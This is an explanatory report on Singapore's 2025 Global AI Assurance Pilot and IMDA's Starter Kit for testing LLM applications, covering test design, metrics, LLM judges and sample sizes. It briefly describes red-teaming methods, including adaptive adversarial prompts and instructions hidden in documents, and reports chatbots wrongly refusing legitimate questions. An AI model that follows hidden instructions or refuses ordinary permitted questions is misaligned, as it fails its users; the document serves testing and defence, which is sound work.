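# Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot for testing generative AI applications

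## How the pilot was set up and who took part

The Global AI Assurance Pilot was a Singaporean programme that ran from February to May 2025. Outside specialists tested generative AI products that companies and public bodies had deployed or were about to deploy. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content. Every product in the pilot contained at least one large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to reply to text it receives. Seventeen organisations brought products and sixteen testing firms took part. The organisers wanted to find out what to test in such products and how to test it.

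The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, ran the pilot. IMDA is the government agency that develops and regulates Singapore's technology and media sectors. The Foundation aims to give organisations access to reliable AI testing. When it opened in June 2023, seven premier members, including companies that sell AI, guided its strategy. The members were IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investment company Temasek, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023).

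IMDA had been moving towards outside testing for some years. In May 2022 it launched AI Verify, which covered only traditional AI and which NUS Law's *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes* describes as a voluntary self-assessment. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and AI Verify Foundation announce first of its kind Generative AI* (2023), the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox of October 2023 was meant to bring together a model developer, a company using the model and a third-party tester in each case where possible. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, an open-source evaluation toolkit.

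### The case for testing applications

Here, an application means a product built around a large language model (LLM), including its prompts, data, filters and workflow. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), one of the pilot's case studies, describes the four parts of the public chatbot at Singapore's Changi Airport. The first filters out inappropriate or off-topic questions. The second searches a store of curated airport information. The third, the LLM, writes an answer from the search results, and the fourth checks that answer against content policies before the traveller sees it. This design, in which the application fetches documents and the model answers from them, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Testing only the LLM would not show whether the filter rejects reasonable questions or whether the search finds the right page.

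The organisers based their argument on two such differences, which they called context and complexity. Context covers the organisation and industry in which an application is used, and what its users expect of it. In its main report on the pilot, the AI Verify Foundation said that a hospital can tolerate far less "hallucination" (confident output with no basis in fact) than an internal staff helpdesk can. The same model could serve both, but an error rate that is acceptable for the helpdesk could be dangerous in the hospital.

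Complexity refers to the number of places where something can go wrong. AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes an example from the Singaporean bank UOB. Staff submit public documents such as company accounts, which a technical team validates and uploads. The application rejects files that are in the wrong format or contain sensitive content. Other models rank the retrieved material, and an LLM, Meta's Llama 3.1, drafts the answer from a prompt the user picks from a library. The user then corrects the draft. A fault at any of these steps can spoil the answer even if the LLM is sound.

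Most testing work at the time dealt with the safety of the models themselves. The AI Verify Foundation called that work necessary but not sufficient, and wanted attention to shift to the reliability of whole applications. This argument is hard to fault in itself, but it also rested on the organisers' openly stated belief that generative AI can do enormous good for society and the economy if public and private organisations adopt it at scale. The pilot was not designed to test that belief. Testing was meant to encourage adoption, which fits an agency whose job includes growing the industry.

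Third-party assurance is evidence about a system that comes from an outside party and gives others a basis for trust. Singapore had already argued for it in AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), by analogy with finance and healthcare, where independent verification is routine. The usual reason for using an outside party is that people who check their own work have a conflict of interest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives that reason too, but uses "assurance" more broadly than the pilot did. Borrowing from business accounting, it reserves the word for an evaluation that covers both a system's outcomes and the process of building it, and that can take place at any stage of the system's life. In its terms, technical tests of a finished product are closer to an audit, which it treats as one major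 element of assurance.

### Launch, timetable and ground rules

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the pilot at the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. She presented it alongside a joint report with Japan on whether LLM safeguards work in ten languages, and the results of an exercise in which more than 350 people probed four LLMs for cultural bias. IMDA said in *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) that the pilot would shape future assurance standards and help the market for third-party assurance grow, in Singapore and abroad.

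AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot*, the programme's overview page, sets out a tight schedule, with February for recruiting participants, March and April for testing, and May for drawing the lessons together. Some of the testing seems to have continued into May. On 29 May the organisers presented their findings at the Asia Tech x Singapore conference, along with draft testing guidelines that drew on them.

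The organisers had three goals. The first was to provide material for future standards on the technical testing of generative AI applications. The second was to lay the foundations of a viable assurance market by making deployers more aware of how outside testing can help them and by preparing for a possible accreditation scheme. The third was to inform development plans for testing software, both commercial products and the organisers' own Moonshot. None of these goals required them to judge any particular application.

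The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules for taking part:

1. The application had to use at least one LLM or multimodal model (one that also handles images, sound or video).
2. It had to be live or intended to go live; proofs of concept did not qualify.
3. The exercise had to consist of technical testing, and not of checks on whether an organisation had followed a process.
4. The test had to address the application, and not just the model underneath.
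5. An outside party had to do the testing, meaning an organisation other than the one that had built or deployed the application.

The pilot was limited to technical testing, unlike assurance as Kim and colleagues define it. Testers did not have to interview a deployer's managers or review how its developers had made their decisions. But the pilot was stricter about independence, because it required testers to come from a separate organisation. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system as a third party, which could include a colleague from another department.

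IMDA and the Foundation did not seek access to the test results, and this condition did more than any of the other five to determine what the pilot could find out. They asked participants how they saw the risks, how they designed and carried out the tests, and what they learnt, but left the scores with the deployer and the tester.

This condition probably made recruitment easier, though the evidence is indirect. Several deployers were banks or healthcare organisations, and they were careful even with their own testers. UOB did not let the accounting and consulting firm PwC use the exact prompts from its live chatbot, so the performance PwC measured was only "a proxy" for the real tool's, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Standard Chartered, which also worked with PwC, needed considerable time for internal risk reviews and contracts before testing could begin, according to AI Verify Foundation's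 *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025). It is difficult to imagine either bank joining if it had to give a government agency a list of its application's failures. The organisers evidently thought the condition worth keeping. Under the terms of the programme that succeeded the pilot, set out in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results go to IMDA or any other regulator only if a participant asks.

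The organisers could not say how well any application had done because they had no scores to publish or compare. They also could not check whether a tester had judged correctly or whether a deployer had fixed what the tester found. Deployers could still discuss their own results, and a few did so in general terms. The Swiss software company Unique reported in *AI Verify Foundation* that about 200 tests of its investment research assistant had led it to adjust the assistant's search and prompts, but it gave no scores. Changi General Hospital and its tester shared some observations about their methods but kept the results "confidential to the deployer and tester", according to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). PwC attached a disclaimer to the Standard Chartered case study warning readers not to rely on it for any purpose other than the pilot.

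This fits poorly with the word "assurance" in the pilot's name. If assurance is evidence on which others can base their trust, the deployers received some, but their customers, patients and regulators received none. The public instead received an account of how specialists test.

### The participants and their applications

In the pilot, a deployer was an organisation that had built an application or put it into use, and a tester was an outside firm that had done neither. Five of the seventeen deployers (MIND Interview, Tookitaki, Unique, ultra mAInds and Fourtitude) submitted products they had built for their business clients rather than for their own use.

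Some deployers and testers had found each other before they joined, and the AI Verify Foundation matched the rest. Most applications had one tester, but two had a pair. PRISM Eval of Paris and Guardrails AI of San Francisco tested Changi Airport's chatbot, and AIQURIS and AIDX tested the enterprise search platform of ultra mAInds. AIDX tested three applications, and PwC and Resaro tested two each. Ragas, the sixteenth specialist firm, gave advice and had no deployer, so fifteen firms did the testing. At least some of them appear to have worked unpaid, since the Foundation later referred to specialists who might already have tested an application free of charge in the pilot. Young testing firms gained a real product to practise on and a case study to show to customers.

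The pairs below give an idea of the range.

| Deployer | Tester | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Changi Airport Group | PRISM Eval; Guardrails AI | AskMax, a chatbot for travellers and visitors |
| Changi General Hospital | SoftServe | Summaries of colonoscopy and tissue reports, with a recommendation on follow-up |
| Standard Chartered | PwC | Draft emails from wealth managers to their clients |
| MIND Interview | Fairly AI | Scoring of job candidates' interview answers |
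| CheckMate | Advai | On-demand checker of scams and facts |
| NCS | Parasoft | Assistant that restructures existing program code |
| Tookitaki | Resaro | Assistant for anti-money-laundering investigations |
| Unnamed insurer | Verify AI | Public chatbot on road safety |

Three deployers stayed anonymous: the insurer in the table, a wealth management institution whose investment tool LatticeFlow AI tested, and a high-tech manufacturer whose multilingual knowledge bot Vulcan tested. The drug company MSD was named but at first kept its use case confidential. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* describes the use case as drafting clinical study reports.

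About half of the 33 organisations came from Singapore. The others came from Canada, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the deployers worked in ten industries. All of them had volunteered. An organisation that offers its product to an outside tester is likely to be more confident in it, or better organised, than most, so the seventeen applications tested are not a fair sample of the generative AI applications in use in 2025. Even with a full set of scores, readers could have learned little about the rest.

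The AI Verify Foundation counted sixteen of the seventeen applications as live, but only nine of those were in full production. The other seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and the one application not counted as live was still in testing. Twelve applications served people inside an organisation, and ten of those were for specialists such as software engineers. The remaining five served customers or the public.

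Twelve applications also had a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. At UOB, for example, staff check and amend the chatbot's text before they use it. Partly because of this review, the bank and PwC rated the risk of bias as low to medium. The other five applications had no such check built into the workflow, although people were still closely involved around it.

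Most of the seventeen applications used their models in several ways, with an average of about four. Summarising was the most common use, in fifteen applications, followed by RAG in thirteen and extracting data from unstructured documents in twelve. Ten held multi-turn conversations, eight classified things or made recommendations, and six translated. Only three used an LLM to direct an agentic workflow, in which the software plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The pilot's lessons therefore come mostly from applications that find, condense and explain information for someone else to act on.

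## How the applications were tested and what was learnt

The findings of 29 May 2025 came with case studies of all seventeen applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*. They concern method and come down to four recommendations:

1. Test what matters. The application's context should decide which risks to test.
2. Don't expect test data to be fit for purpose. Someone will have to make or adapt it.
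3. Look under the hood. Checks on the steps inside an application can explain a bad output.
4. Use LLMs as judges, but with skill and caution.

The organisers added that testing still depends on human experts at every stage.

The AI Verify Foundation listed four choices in designing a test: the risk, the metric that quantifies it, the data that goes into the application, and the evaluator. The evaluator is the person, rule or model that scores the output.

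### Risks and metrics

Each deployer named the risks that worried it most, and its tester then tested some of them. Inaccuracy came up in 15 of the 17 applications. The organisers counted incomplete answers under the same heading, as well as a lack of robustness, meaning a failure to keep giving acceptable answers when conditions vary. Nine applications were tested for breaches of regulations or internal rules, and nine for unsafe content. Unfair bias and damage to reputation came up in five applications each, and security and data leaks in three each.

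Some deployers, such as Standard Chartered and NCS, started from a comprehensive list of risks and rated each one for their application. Others started by asking what would hurt their own users. Fourtitude, whose customer service chatbot was meant for Malaysia and its neighbours, worried that an LLM trained overseas would offend racial, cultural or religious sensitivities. Fourtitude also prioritised accuracy and friendliness, but its tester AIDX had to leave both out of the pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025). Starting from the users was often faster, though a deployer might later have to justify the risks it had skipped.

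The meaning of a result depended on exactly how the tester defined the metric. Changi Airport's metric for false refusals was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. This helps in tuning an overcautious filter, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot refuses legitimate questions. A chatbot that refused only two questions in a thousand, both wrongly, would score 100%.

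To test MIND Interview's candidate-scoring tool for bias, Fairly AI attached identical answers to synthetic candidates of different sex and race and calculated impact ratios, as described in AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025). An impact ratio divides one group's rate of favourable scores by that of the best-scoring group. A ratio of 80% or more counted as a pass, in line with the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice. The design is good because a lasting gap in scores for identical answers can only come from the candidate's profile. For the same reason, the threshold looks lenient. In real hiring, differences in candidates' answers may explain some of the gap, but in this test a steady ratio of 85% would pass even though the answers could not explain the gap.

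To test robustness at Standard Chartered, PwC had the bank's tool draft several emails for the same customer and measured how similar they were. This captures only consistency, since emails that all repeated the same mistake would score well. PwC measured accuracy separately, by counting statements that contradicted the input data and statements that had no basis in it. The AI Verify Foundation warned that off-the-shelf "faithfulness" metrics can blur this distinction. Some measure whether the source supports an answer, while others measure only whether the source contradicts it. The second kind would miss an invented detail that the source never mentions.

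Even experts can disagree about when an LLM's inference becomes a hallucination. Knovel Engineering tested a document assistant for the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which serves Singapore's public safety services. Knovel marked a summary correct only if every essential fact was present and accurate. The LLM often drew conclusions that the documents did not state, and according to AI Verify Foundation's *Productivity Co-pilot* (2025), separating useful inferences from hallucinations was harder than expected.

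### Where the test data came from

Thirteen of the 17 deployers and their testers had trouble finding or generating relevant test data. No other difficulty affected more than five. They drew test data from four sources, often combining them.

| Source | What it is | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation testing | Many realistic, non-adversarial cases, including rare ones | 10 | Travellers' conversations with Changi Airport's chatbot |
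| Use-case data | A fixed set of cases for one application, historical or synthetic | 9 | Past medical reports at Changi General Hospital |
| Red teaming | Adversarial probing that can adapt to the application's replies | 7 | Attempts to extract secrets from a manufacturer's knowledge bot |
| Benchmark | A standard set of prompts with predefined answers or scoring criteria | 5 | Generic content safety tests |

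These counts come from a chart in the main report. They do not quite match AI Verify Foundation's *Executive Summary*, which reports that testers used use-case data most often. The difference may be due to labelling, since synthetic data for a single application could count as either simulation or use-case data.

Public benchmarks came last because they can only cover risks that many applications share. AIDX could use them to check whether the health assistant of Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, produced toxic or harmful content, according to AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025). But no public benchmark contains the correct answers to questions about one company's internal documents.

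Advai, a British firm, tested how the scam checker CheckMate withstands attacks, for which benchmarks are plentiful. It began with 450 benchmark prompts, 400 of them from two public collections. Its experts then wrote 386 more, and LLMs generated another 380 in the same style as the experts' prompts. The benchmarks were not a strong indicator of overall robustness, according to AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025). CheckMate restricts what its LLM may do and reviews its inputs and outputs, so it behaves differently from the general-purpose systems for which people write benchmarks.

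Testers had to work to produce suitable data. AIDX turned 68 prompts from Fourtitude into 680 attacks by applying ten methods to each. The anti-money-laundering company Tookitaki had no client data to offer, so its tester Resaro created 400 sets of alert data for the application to write up, including 100 in Mandarin and 100 with planted errors such as negative ages. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes these sets, along with 300 queries for the product's chatbot. PwC could not use UOB's live prompts and had no access to the bank's approved answers, so it wrote its own from public documents about ten arbitrarily chosen companies. Such synthetic data shows how an application handles the problems its tester thought of, but real users may bring others.

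### Evaluators and LLM-as-judge

Human experts are the usual gold standard for scoring outputs, but they are slow and expensive. A rule-based check, such as a script that compares two numbers, is fast and transparent but cannot assess the tone of an email. Measures of textual similarity and small specialised models fall between these two. In the LLM-as-judge method, a tester gives an LLM the output, the criteria and sometimes a correct answer, and asks it for a score.

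LLM judges and human reviewers were the most common evaluators, each used in 13 or 14 applications. The main report's text gives 14 for LLM judges, 13 for human reviewers and ten for rule-based evaluation, while its table gives 13, 14 and nine. By either count, testers seldom relied on a single kind of evaluator.

Leigh Bates of PwC, which has built testing toolkits around LLM judges, argued for using them in a guest essay in the main report. They can assess qualitative criteria such as helpfulness, and they can score far more outputs than an expert could read, without fatigue. A deployer can also keep using the same judge to monitor an application after launch. Bates acknowledged that a judge depends heavily on the wording of its prompt, that its reasoning is hard to audit, and that it may favour output from its own family of models, although PwC had not observed such favouritism in its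 own assessments. The AI Verify Foundation also warned of "silent failures", where a judge goes wrong without anyone noticing.

The main safeguard was to check the LLM judges against human judgement. PwC had experts score some of Standard Chartered's email drafts on the same metrics as the judge. Guardrails AI refined its judges for Changi Airport over three or four rounds, then had reviewers check a sample of the results. Verify AI, which tested the road safety chatbot, found LLM judges "viable but unreliable without additional safeguards" (AI Verify Foundation, *Public Road Safety Chatbot*, 2025), so it checked them using human annotators and statistical methods.

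The case studies of Standard Chartered and Changi Airport do not give the rate at which LLM judges and humans agreed, so it is hard to tell how good the judges were. They do support the more modest conclusion that experienced testers did not trust an LLM judge until they had checked it.

### Changi General Hospital: testing inside the application

Changi General Hospital's application reads free-text reports on a colonoscopy and on the tissue removed during it. An LLM extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of the polyps (growths on the lining of the bowel), and recommends when the patient should return for another examination. The recommendation should follow guidelines from the US Multi-Society Task Force. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application at scale without a person verifying every summary. It had been scoring summaries with an open-source metric and wanted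 something more reliable. Such a general metric may weight every statement in a summary equally, even though a wrong polyp count can make the whole summary useless.

The hospital and its tester, SoftServe, used about 100 anonymised reports for which experts had supplied the correct facts and recommendations. They first compared the application's final output with the experts' answers. A mismatch could mean that the LLM had misread the report or misapplied the guideline, and these faults need different repairs. The hospital therefore changed its prompt so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format. SoftServe wrote the guideline's decision tree as a Python script, which made two further checks possible.

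| Check | What it compares | Fault it can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The recommendation and the expert's recommendation | Something is wrong, but not where |
| Extracted facts | The application's facts and the expert's facts | The LLM misread the report |
| Decision tree | The recommendation and the one the guideline gives for the extracted facts | The LLM misapplied the guideline |

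Suppose a report describes four polyps and the LLM counts two, so the check on the facts fails. If the LLM then gives the right recommendation for two polyps, the decision-tree check passes, and the developers know to work on extraction. If the LLM counts four polyps but gives the recommendation for two, the check on the facts passes and the decision-tree check fails.

The extra checks also showed that the recommendation was sometimes right even though the extracted facts were wrong, according to the AI Verify Foundation's case study. Several findings can lead to the same recommendation. If both the number of polyps and the size of the largest one call for an early return, for example, the LLM can get the size wrong and still give the right date. A test of the final output alone would have passed these cases, but the same mistake could lead to a wrong date for another patient.

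The checks had faults. SoftServe's script did not cover some unusual cases, so a mismatch did not always mean that the application was wrong. SoftServe designed a check for contradictions within the experts' answers but did not run it during the pilot. Python rules replaced an LLM judge in the two new checks, but an LLM still extracted some of the facts for comparison.

The two teams spent about 30 hours on this work, which is little for a medical application. Not every deployer could copy the method, because it requires a task with a clear right answer and an application that reveals its intermediate results. Testers of four of the 17 applications complained that they could not trace what happened inside them. The hospital also did not get the evidence it needed to do without human checking. According to the case study, an expert must stay involved, and 100 reports could not capture the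 variety of the real ones.

### Changi Airport: testing from outside

Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, using different methods but examining only its replies. Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations on each topic the chatbot covers, using the airport's own information to make them realistic. One automated judge split each reply into separate claims and checked whether that information supported each one. Two more checked for toxic language and needless refusals. Partway through, the team changed its priorities because the conversations showed recurring patterns. The airport's Joe Chiu said in Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) that the simulation had helped to identify cases the airport had previously overlooked or tested too little. Guardrails AI sells the simulation tool, so it had an interest in choosing a favourable quotation, but the team's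 change of priorities also suggests that the simulation was useful.

PRISM Eval did the red teaming, using software that sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and manipulation, and adapted them as it went. An LLM judge scored each reply from -2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information. A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. PRISM Eval could then report how many steps an attacker needed on average, but the industry has no accepted threshold for how many steps are enough for a public chatbot. For context, PRISM Eval compared AskMax with bare LLMs, while acknowledging that they differ from an application with its own filters and document search.

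Simulation and red teaming test for different problems. Simulated travellers may reveal that the chatbot gives a wrong answer about transit, which no attacker would look for. Neither method could locate the cause of an error as SoftServe's checks did, because a wrong answer from AskMax might come from the search or from the LLM, and testers cannot tell which from the replies alone.

### What the case studies disclosed about results

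The account of the insurer's road safety chatbot is the most candid about results, though it gives no failure rates. Verify AI found that the chatbot hallucinated frequently and often refused reasonable questions about safety. Many of the errors counted in its accuracy scores were refusals. Verify AI could not see the documents the chatbot retrieved, which made it hard to confirm or explain hallucinations.

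CheckMate fared better, resisting a variety of attacks. Advai credited CheckMate's design more than its choice of LLM, pointing out that it reviews inputs and outputs separately and that users cannot hold a long conversation with it. That is plausible, but Advai did not test a version of CheckMate without these features. AIDX ran the same tests on Fourtitude's chatbot and on its underlying LLM, and reported that the chatbot's safeguards had improved safety. The accompanying chart is a "disguised illustration" of the results, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

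### Human experts and the effort of testing

Experts chose the risks, refined the metrics, labelled the data, checked the automated judges and interpreted the results. "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust", the Foundation's Shameek Kundu said in *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board. The evidence that experts were needed comes from participants' experience, since nobody ran the same test with and without them. The hospital case still makes the need hard to doubt, because without a clinician's answers SoftServe would have had nothing to compare the facts with.

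The AI Verify Foundation observed that organisations accept in theory that they should involve experts early, but underestimate how much of the experts' time testing will take. Access to experts was a problem for four of the 17 applications. To make the experts' work more useful, Ragas, a startup that advised the pilot, suggested asking them to judge only one to three qualities of each answer and to give a reason each time, because a bare "fail" does not help anyone improve an automated judge.

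Many deployers and testers needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Test Implementation*. The two banks that worked with PwC needed far more, about 620 hours for Standard Chartered and 600 for UOB. The extra hours did not result in more test cases, as Verify AI and the insurer sent the chatbot 160,000 queries in about 46 hours of combined work. At UOB, testing had to avoid disturbing other systems on the same infrastructure, so someone had to paste each prompt into a sandbox copy by hand. Much of PwC's time at Standard Chartered went into planning, writing custom prompts for the judges and expert review.

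### What a few hundred test cases can support

Participants spent so much of the pilot choosing tests that they had little time left to run them. Most used a few hundred test cases, and whether that is enough depends on how rare the failures are.

In another guest essay in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That figure is too low. If each prompt independently has a 0.01% chance of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 prompts is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the test has only a 63% chance of catching one. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. The higher number strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that brute force is a hopeless way to find rare failures and that testers should look for them deliberately.

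By the same arithmetic, if 300 independent cases produce no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 100 cases, the number tested at the hospital, the limit would be about 3%. A chatbot that answers 1,000 questions a day with a 1% failure rate would still give about ten bad answers daily.

Small tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, 300 cases will almost certainly reveal the problem, and a tester who sees 30 failures can place the true rate between roughly 7% and 14%. That is enough for a deployer to know that an application needs work. It may not be enough to show that a repair has helped, because a fall from 10% to 7% between two separate samples of 300 could easily be chance.

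All these figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble real use, but the pilot's data often met neither condition. AIDX's 680 attacks came from 68 seed prompts, with ten variants each. If all 680 had failed, but the variants of each seed tended to succeed or fail together, the result would be closer to 68 independent trials than to 680, and the 95% limit would rise from about 0.4% to about 4%. PRISM Eval used 27,000 prompts, but they were attacks, so the share that succeeded did not measure how often an ordinary traveller would receive a harmful reply.

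## The Starter Kit: from the pilot's lessons to testing guidelines

IMDA released draft testing guidelines alongside the pilot's findings in May 2025, and later developed them into its Starter Kit, a voluntary guide to testing applications built on LLMs. The pilot's participants had asked for industry standards on what to test and how, an accreditation framework and more automation. In the pilot's main report, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), the organisers called the draft "an initial step" towards meeting some of these requests.

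The draft covered four risks, which BioSpectrum Asia listed as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to defeat an application's safeguards). IMDA took comments until 25 June 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*. In January 2026, IMDA published version 1.0 as the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which added a fifth risk, bias in decision making.

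The pilot was only one of the Starter Kit's sources. More than 60 companies replied to the consultation, and IMDA held workshops with industry and reviewed recent research. It also worked with AI experts from the Cyber Security Agency and from GovTech, the agency responsible for the government's technology.

The Starter Kit turns all four of the pilot's recommendations into working instructions. Choosing risks by context is now the first step of the procedure, and looking under the hood has become "component testing". Because ready-made test data is rarely suitable, IMDA encourages deployers to write their own with the help of experts, and to expand a small set synthetically if necessary. It accepts LLM judges as a supplement to human judgement, with experts checking a sample of the LLMs' scores. Several of the pilot's tests, including those of Changi Airport, Tookitaki and CheckMate, serve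 as case studies.

The guidelines improve on one of the pilot's metrics. Changi Airport's metric was the share of all refusals that were wrong, but IMDA uses the share of legitimate requests that are refused, which is what a user would want to know.

### Choosing the risks and testing for them

The procedure has three steps. A deployer first identifies the relevant risks and sets a threshold, or passing mark, for each. It then runs the tests. Finally, it assesses the results and decides whether to launch, repair or retest the application.

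To identify the risks, the deployer lists how people will use the application, checks which of the five risks apply to each use, and judges whether a failure would do serious harm. IMDA gives the example of a medical chatbot for hospital staff that summarises patients' histories and advises on triage. A summary might leave out an illness or invent one, and the triage advice might systematically recommend less care for some groups of patients. IMDA suggests that data leaks and adversarial prompts may matter less here because only staff use the chatbot, though it still advises a small test for each. A small test may not be enough if the chatbot reads documents from outside the hospital, since an attacker can hide instructions in a file without using the chatbot.

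Testing starts with the application's outputs and then moves to its components. Output testing treats the application as a black box and checks whether its answers meet expectations. Component testing examines parts such as the filters, the document search or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the LLM). A tester can try a component by itself, or switch it off and see how the application's results change. Component testing mainly helps explain bad outputs, but IMDA also recommends it when outputs look good, because an application can give the right answer after fetching irrelevant documents. Changi General Hospital had found a similar problem when its application gave correct recommendations based on wrong facts.

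| Risk | What output tests check | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Whether answers on the application's own subject are correct, and whether it declines other subjects | Document search and the LLM's use of what it finds |
| Bias in decision making | Whether errors differ between groups, and whether irrelevant personal details change a decision | LLM, system prompt, input filters |
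| Undesirable content | What harmful content the application produces, how easily, and whether it refuses harmless requests | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | What sensitive data it reveals, how easily, and whether it withholds data it should share | Input and output filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Whether attacks typed by a user or hidden in a document override its safeguards | Input and output filters, system prompt |

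Some of these tests need data that only the deployer can supply. To test for leaks, for example, a deployer can add "canary phrases" to the application's document store. These are invented markers that appear nowhere else, so if one turns up in an answer, the application has revealed something from the store.

IMDA describes two methods of testing for bias. Parity testing compares errors across groups, such as whether a hiring tool overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. It requires a correct answer for every candidate, and the deployer must also choose a definition of fairness, because no tool can satisfy every definition at once. In perturbation testing, which needs no correct answers, the tester changes one detail that should not matter, such as the sex on a CV, and counts how many decisions change.

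Perturbation testing can find problems that the four-fifths rule, which Fairly AI used in the pilot, would miss. Suppose changing the sex on 100 CVs flips ten decisions, five in each direction. Men and women still have the same success rate, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule, even though one decision in ten changed when the candidate's sex did. The tester should also rerun the unchanged CVs, because LLM outputs vary from run to run and some of those decisions might have flipped anyway.

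### Setting the pass mark

The Starter Kit sets no universal pass mark. IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds because, as the pilot's organisers had argued, the tolerable error rate depends on context. Organisations should set these thresholds before testing, so that the results cannot influence which failures they decide to accept. They may revise a threshold later, in either direction, if they document the evidence for the change. Because the guidelines are voluntary, much depends on the deployer's honesty.

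Some thresholds are non-negotiable "hard gates". A minimum set by a regulator is a hard gate, even if it allows some errors. IMDA also recommends a hard gate of zero failures on benchmark prompts about illegal content, such as child sexual exploitation material or terrorism, and about high-stakes topics such as self-harm. The deployer repairs and retests the application until no failures remain. IMDA acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce such content in rare cases. Repeated repairs also make the final score less informative, because fixing every failure on a known list of prompts shows little about how the application handles other prompts.

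Where no absolute limit exists, a deployer can use a comparative threshold, such as requiring the application to do at least as well as the people who did the job before, a competing product, the underlying LLM or its own previous version. Meeting such a threshold doesn't guarantee that the application is good enough, since a chatbot can be safer than its predecessor and still be unsafe. For a novel application with nothing to compare it to, IMDA suggests basing the threshold on a quick sample test. This loses some of the benefit of setting the threshold in advance, because the deployer has already seen some of the results.

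GovTech's Litmus, a service that lets government agencies test their LLM applications, combines an overall threshold with hard gates. It has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate responses in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, so it could give 80 unsafe responses on the full set and still pass. Agencies can change this threshold, which is below 100% because most users are harmless and no application can resist every ingenious attack. The hard gates cover harmful specialised advice and responses that could mislead citizens. Even one such failure requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

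### What 95 safe responses out of 100 can show

IMDA suggests a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If a deployer adopts the 95% threshold and gets 95 safe responses from 100 prompts, the application passes. But if those prompts are a random sample of the ones the deployer cares about, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of safe responses runs from about 89% to 98%.

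A score of exactly 95% is therefore weak evidence that the application meets the threshold. An application with a true rate of 93%, which should fail, would pass this test about three times in ten. With 100 prompts, only a perfect score would put the whole interval above 95%. With 1,600 prompts, as in Litmus, a score just over 96% would be enough.

IMDA does recommend confidence intervals in its advice on analysing results, but these address the variation between runs of the same test. It tells deployers to run a test several times and calculate the variance and confidence interval of the average score. This is worth doing because an LLM may answer the same prompt safely on one run and unsafely on the next. However, repeating the test cannot show whether the prompts were a good sample. If ten runs of the same 100 prompts all score between 94 and 96, the interval across runs will be only about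 one percentage point wide. If the application always gave identical answers, the interval would have zero width, but the deployer would know no more about how it would answer a new prompt than after the first run.

The remedy is to use more prompts and more varied ones, which IMDA recommends for riskier applications, but it does not connect its suggested numbers to a margin of error. Breaking scores down by topic, as IMDA also advises, helps to find weak spots but makes each sample smaller. If the 100 prompts cover five topics equally, each topic has 20, and 19 safe responses out of 20 are consistent with a true safe-response rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. In a footnote, IMDA also repeats the pilot report's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for catching rare failures.

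The Starter Kit's advice to read the failures is more useful with small samples. An application that is 99% accurate may still be unfit for use if the remaining 1% of answers are dangerous, and a deployer can see that only by reading them. Doing so may also reveal that the application was fine and the LLM judge was wrong. IMDA recommends that, after launch, deployers run scheduled checks on a small subset of the original prompts, add test cases when users report problems, and repeat the same benchmarks after any major change, such as a new LLM.

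### The Singapore Airlines test

One case study in the Starter Kit comes from an earlier IMDA sandbox for generative AI. Resaro tested a search assistant that uses Singapore Airlines' own documents to answer travel questions on the airline's public website. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the test design in enough detail for others to copy it.

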